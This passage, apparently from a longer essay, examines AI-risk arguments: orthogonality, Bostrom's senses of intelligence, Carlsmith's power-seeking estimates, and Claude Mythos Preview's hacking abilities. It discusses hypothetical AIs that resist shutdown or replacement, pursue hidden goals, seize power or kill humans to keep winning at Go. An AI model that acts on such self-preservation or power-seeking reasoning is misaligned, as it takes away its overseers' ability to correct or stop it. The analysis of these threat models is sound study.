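Both programs started at roughly the level of a strong amateur, but one crossing took almost five times as long as the other. Machine intelligence as a whole has no crossing time unless somebody decides which fields count. If every field counts, the crossing began when machines passed us at arithmetic in the 1940s and has lasted eighty years so far. Safety depends on the crossing time in fields such as hacking or persuasion, because that is how long people have to react between the first useful machine and an unbeatable one.

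### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, though people often picture it as a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Müller and Cannon doubt that either has only one dimension, but we can state the thesis without the graph by saying that a machine with any given set of abilities could use them for more or less any final goal. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then argue as if hostile goals were likely. Showing that such goals are likely would take separate evidence about how developers train AI.

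Müller and Cannon's main objection is that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise and instrumental intelligence in the second. They conclude that neither kind could serve in both premises.

Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence is too narrow to threaten us. Game-playing programs already have more of it than any human, but a chess program can't deal with anything outside chess. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans in the way. To realise this, the computer has to think about the world outside the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They think a machine that can do this could also ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

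Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet these people also suppose that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

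Another of their examples works less well. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who carries out orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who might give up a battle to win the war. But the general changes her plans to serve a fixed goal and never asks whether to win the war, so her reasoning is instrumental by their own definition.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but argues that it would have to judge them by the goals it already has. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always keep its current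 goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions in which an AI would change its goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to make paperclips. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

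He deals with AlphaGo+++ in the same way. The program can certainly consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe false things. If "utility" means pleasure minus pain, the program can know that the claim is true without caring.

Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. In a footnote, he defines an increase in intelligence as an improvement on one or more dimensions with no loss on any other. Because this definition uses dominance, his argument doesn't need a single quantity. But many changes then count as neither an increase nor a decrease. If instruction tuning makes a model better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, as one of the factor studies suggests, the model becomes neither more nor less intelligent by this definition.

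He also admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal. That assumption would be false if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all three are true, should lower the estimate to 7 per cent. This reduction assumes that an AI acting on those truths would let us survive. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality would require an AI to turn all matter, including our brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

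Müller and Cannon also posted their argument on the forum LessWrong as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One reader objected to their first premise, that superintelligent AI will *definitely* escape human control, because most people who worry about AI believe only that it could. Müller and Cannon granted that the argument might not need the stronger version. Another reader listed people who all had general intelligence and still pursued very different goals, including Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem.

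A third reader offered a version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, as a counterexample. It is superintelligent and its goal never changes. Someone answered that AIXI cannot reason about its goals. That is true, but it supports Häggström's side, because an agent could then be extremely good at reaching its goals without being able to question them. However, no real computer could run AIXI, so the example is weak evidence about the machines that people will build.

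The objection therefore succeeds only if knowing what is right tends to make an agent do it. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Three meanings in Bostrom

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which opened a five-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book:

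1. the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform
2. a measurable quantity along a single dimension, much like IQ
3. skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends

The critic then judges how plausible four steps of Bostrom's argument are under each meaning. "Superpowers" are the abilities Bostrom thought would make a machine powerful, such as hacking and social manipulation.

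| Step | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | Meaning 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No single meaning of intelligence makes every step likely, so the critic concludes that Bostrom switches between meanings. For example, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than us at building AI because building AI is one of the things humans do (meaning 1), and then puts intelligence into an equation as one growing number (meaning 2).

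Bostrom could answer by using meaning 1 throughout, since the superpowers then follow almost by definition, but he would then have to dispute the other three verdicts in that column. The critic thinks rapid self-improvement is unlikely because many separate abilities would have to improve. A reader of the post called the single quantity "a red herring", since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. The earlier model of coding and experiment design supports the reader's point, provided that no essential ability stops improving. The argument could also work without rapid self-improvement, because a machine that took thirty years to acquire the superpowers would still have them.

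The conclusions about goals rest on the same idea as Müller and Cannon's objection. The critic finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine able to write poetry and ponder moral dilemmas would want only paperclips. The same reader replied that people with a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills have wanted terrible things. The critic is right that meaning 2 is a poor basis for the argument, and Bostrom himself doubted that we could learn what a machine can do from its IQ.

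### Staying switched on

The instrumental convergence thesis covers survival as well as power. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee works out that it can't do so if it is dead. Writers on the subject usually say that an AI will reason this way once it is "sufficiently intelligent", which suggests a level on a scale.

Whether a system resists being shut down or replaced depends on its ability to plan and what it knows about its situation, rather than on its level of intelligence. A chess program that no human can beat does nothing to stop its owner from closing it. An office assistant that plays chess badly might try to prevent its own replacement if it plans over several days, understands that it is a program, and knows that an engineer intends to replace it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of self-knowledge, called situational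 awareness, among the preconditions for dangerous behaviour. A system with situational awareness knows that it is an AI and whether it is still in training or already in use.

The conclusion therefore depends on the agent having a few particular abilities, each good enough for the job. Besides these abilities, the agent must have a goal that it can serve better by surviving. An AI that cares only about finishing its current sentence has little to gain from surviving after that.

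### From intelligence to power

Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes being asked whether this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. This definition makes it nearly a tautology that the most intelligent agent will be the most powerful. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the link between intelligence and power is a factual claim, which Patel doubts because physicists do not run the world. Anyone who argues that a machine will be brilliant at science and will therefore get its way has switched from the second definition to the first.

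Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink us all.

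The example of powerful politicians is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose intelligence and power both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, which would be a strong link. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would have an expected IQ of about 136, and around 7,500 people would be more intelligent. So even if intelligence mattered a great deal, we would expect the most powerful people to be much less intelligent than the most intelligent people. A reader of Patel's blog made a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

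The same reader noted that one AI can already be a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. Thousands of copies would not need the kind of trust that strangers need to cooperate. They would still need people to give them money, access and legal authority, at least at first, but many people already give AI agents their passwords and company accounts because it saves time.

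In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor propose replacing the word "intelligence" with "capability" and "power". Power is the ability to change one's environment. Humans have gained enormous power through tools, while their brains have stayed much the same. Since AI is another tool, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI.

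They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of people using AI at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. We can test this prediction without measuring intelligence. Chess suggests that any advantage from having people on the team may not last. For some years after 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but the best programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

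The comparison also assumes that the AI does what its user wants. A person using an AI with hidden goals isn't in control of a more powerful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the claim that one rogue system could overpower everybody, because that system would face many people with AI systems of their own. The outcome would then depend on how far ahead the rogue system is, and at which abilities.

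*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but rightly denies that this makes the technology normal. The speed still matters, though, because gradual change gives people more time to notice which abilities are becoming dangerous.

In a 2021 report, later published as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the risk argument without relying on a level of intelligence. He considers AI systems with three properties:

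- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power.

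Carlsmith then estimates the probability that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 (65 per cent), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent), that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40 per cent), that some systems will seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent), that this will disempower nearly all of humanity (40 per cent), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplied together, these first estimates give about 5 per cent. He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

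One can reject any of these numbers without discussing what intelligence is. The first property requires only a comparison with the best humans on each task, and many smaller systems working together could meet it. The vague part is "some set of tasks". Carlsmith notes that the abilities that bring power can change a good deal as society and technology do. Skill at breaking into computers, for example, might bring power today but would not have in 1900.

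### One dangerous ability

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could be used to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as strong across the board but "strikingly capable" at computer security. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others got a similar model.

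Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs, finding flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw). Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into an index for computer security alone. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

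Stating the lead in months makes it easier to understand, but the trend line still depends on Epoch's choice of scale. Anyone can check the lead later with only a ranking, by counting the months until ordinary progress produces an equally good model.

Epoch could not show a comparable jump in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Even "hacking" is therefore too broad a term for some purposes, since a model can improve sharply at one part of it and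 perhaps not at another.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, however, the model's dangerous hacking ability came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, and Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports a striking leap on many benchmarks. This looks like what Epoch called a deep world, at least for abilities as closely related as programming and hacking.

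Most of the risk did not depend on the model's goals. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when staff told it to attack and gave it network access. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals of its own. But a criminal with the model would still have been dangerous, so justifying the restriction did not require the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

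When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it, as the company's researchers later explained. A general index was available, and a single threshold on it might have warned that something had changed, but no one could have learned from it to check web browsers rather than, say, pathogens. General scores also don't reliably show which of two models is the better hacker, since their ranking can differ from one benchmark to another.

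One threshold can mark the onset of danger only if no dangerous ability appears below it. A regulator could make this more likely by setting the threshold low, but many harmless models would then be above it. Such a threshold could sensibly be used to trigger separate tests for hacking, biology and so on, each with its own limit. Those limits require only that models be ranked within each ability. They should also be based on what a model can do, not on how far ahead of its competitors it is. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin argues that the right response to Mythos depends on its absolute ability and on the trend.

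### Do realists and pluralists fear different things?

Oldenburg and colleagues claim that how people understand intelligence shapes which dangers they put first. Realists, who think intelligence is one thing, see superintelligence as the main risk and look for general methods of controlling it. Pluralists, who think it is many things, worry more about particular harms that already exist, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs.

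Someone who thinks scaling laws show machines approaching one general capacity has more reason to expect the trend to continue past us than a pluralist who thinks the same curves show models getting better at our own benchmarks. Among pluralists, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) rejects the idea that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities, tracing it to race science, and the harms that concern her are mostly present ones. LeCun, who calls general intelligence nonsense, has also long dismissed fears of a machine takeover.

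But plenty of people do not fit this pattern. Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that intelligent systems must share a mechanism, yet they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Schneider expects savant systems and still warns about superintelligence. Kurzweil, by contrast, speaks of minds a million times more intelligent than ours and looks forward to them.

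Oldenburg and colleagues describe their two positions as ends of a spectrum, and note that a researcher might believe in one universal process but still test each ability separately. They also acknowledge that some researchers take both superintelligence and present harms seriously, and cite Hendrycks as an example. But their evidence is a selection of papers, so it cannot show how common these mixed positions are. A survey could show this by asking researchers what they think intelligence is and which risks they rank highest.

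Their account of pluralism also counts against the conclusion that pluralists should worry less. Desert ants navigate home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, which works well on bare ground but would fail badly in a forest. If every such strategy counts as intelligent in its own setting, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything, and Oldenburg and colleagues suggest asking about other properties instead, including how dangerous a system is to other agents. A pluralist who asks that about a machine that can write exploits or persuade voters reaches a conclusion close to Carlsmith's.

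The same mixture occurs in law. Oldenburg and colleagues associate realists with rules based on general capability and pluralists with rules for each application, and they cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach. The Act sorts many systems by use, with strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing. But it also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, regardless of its use.
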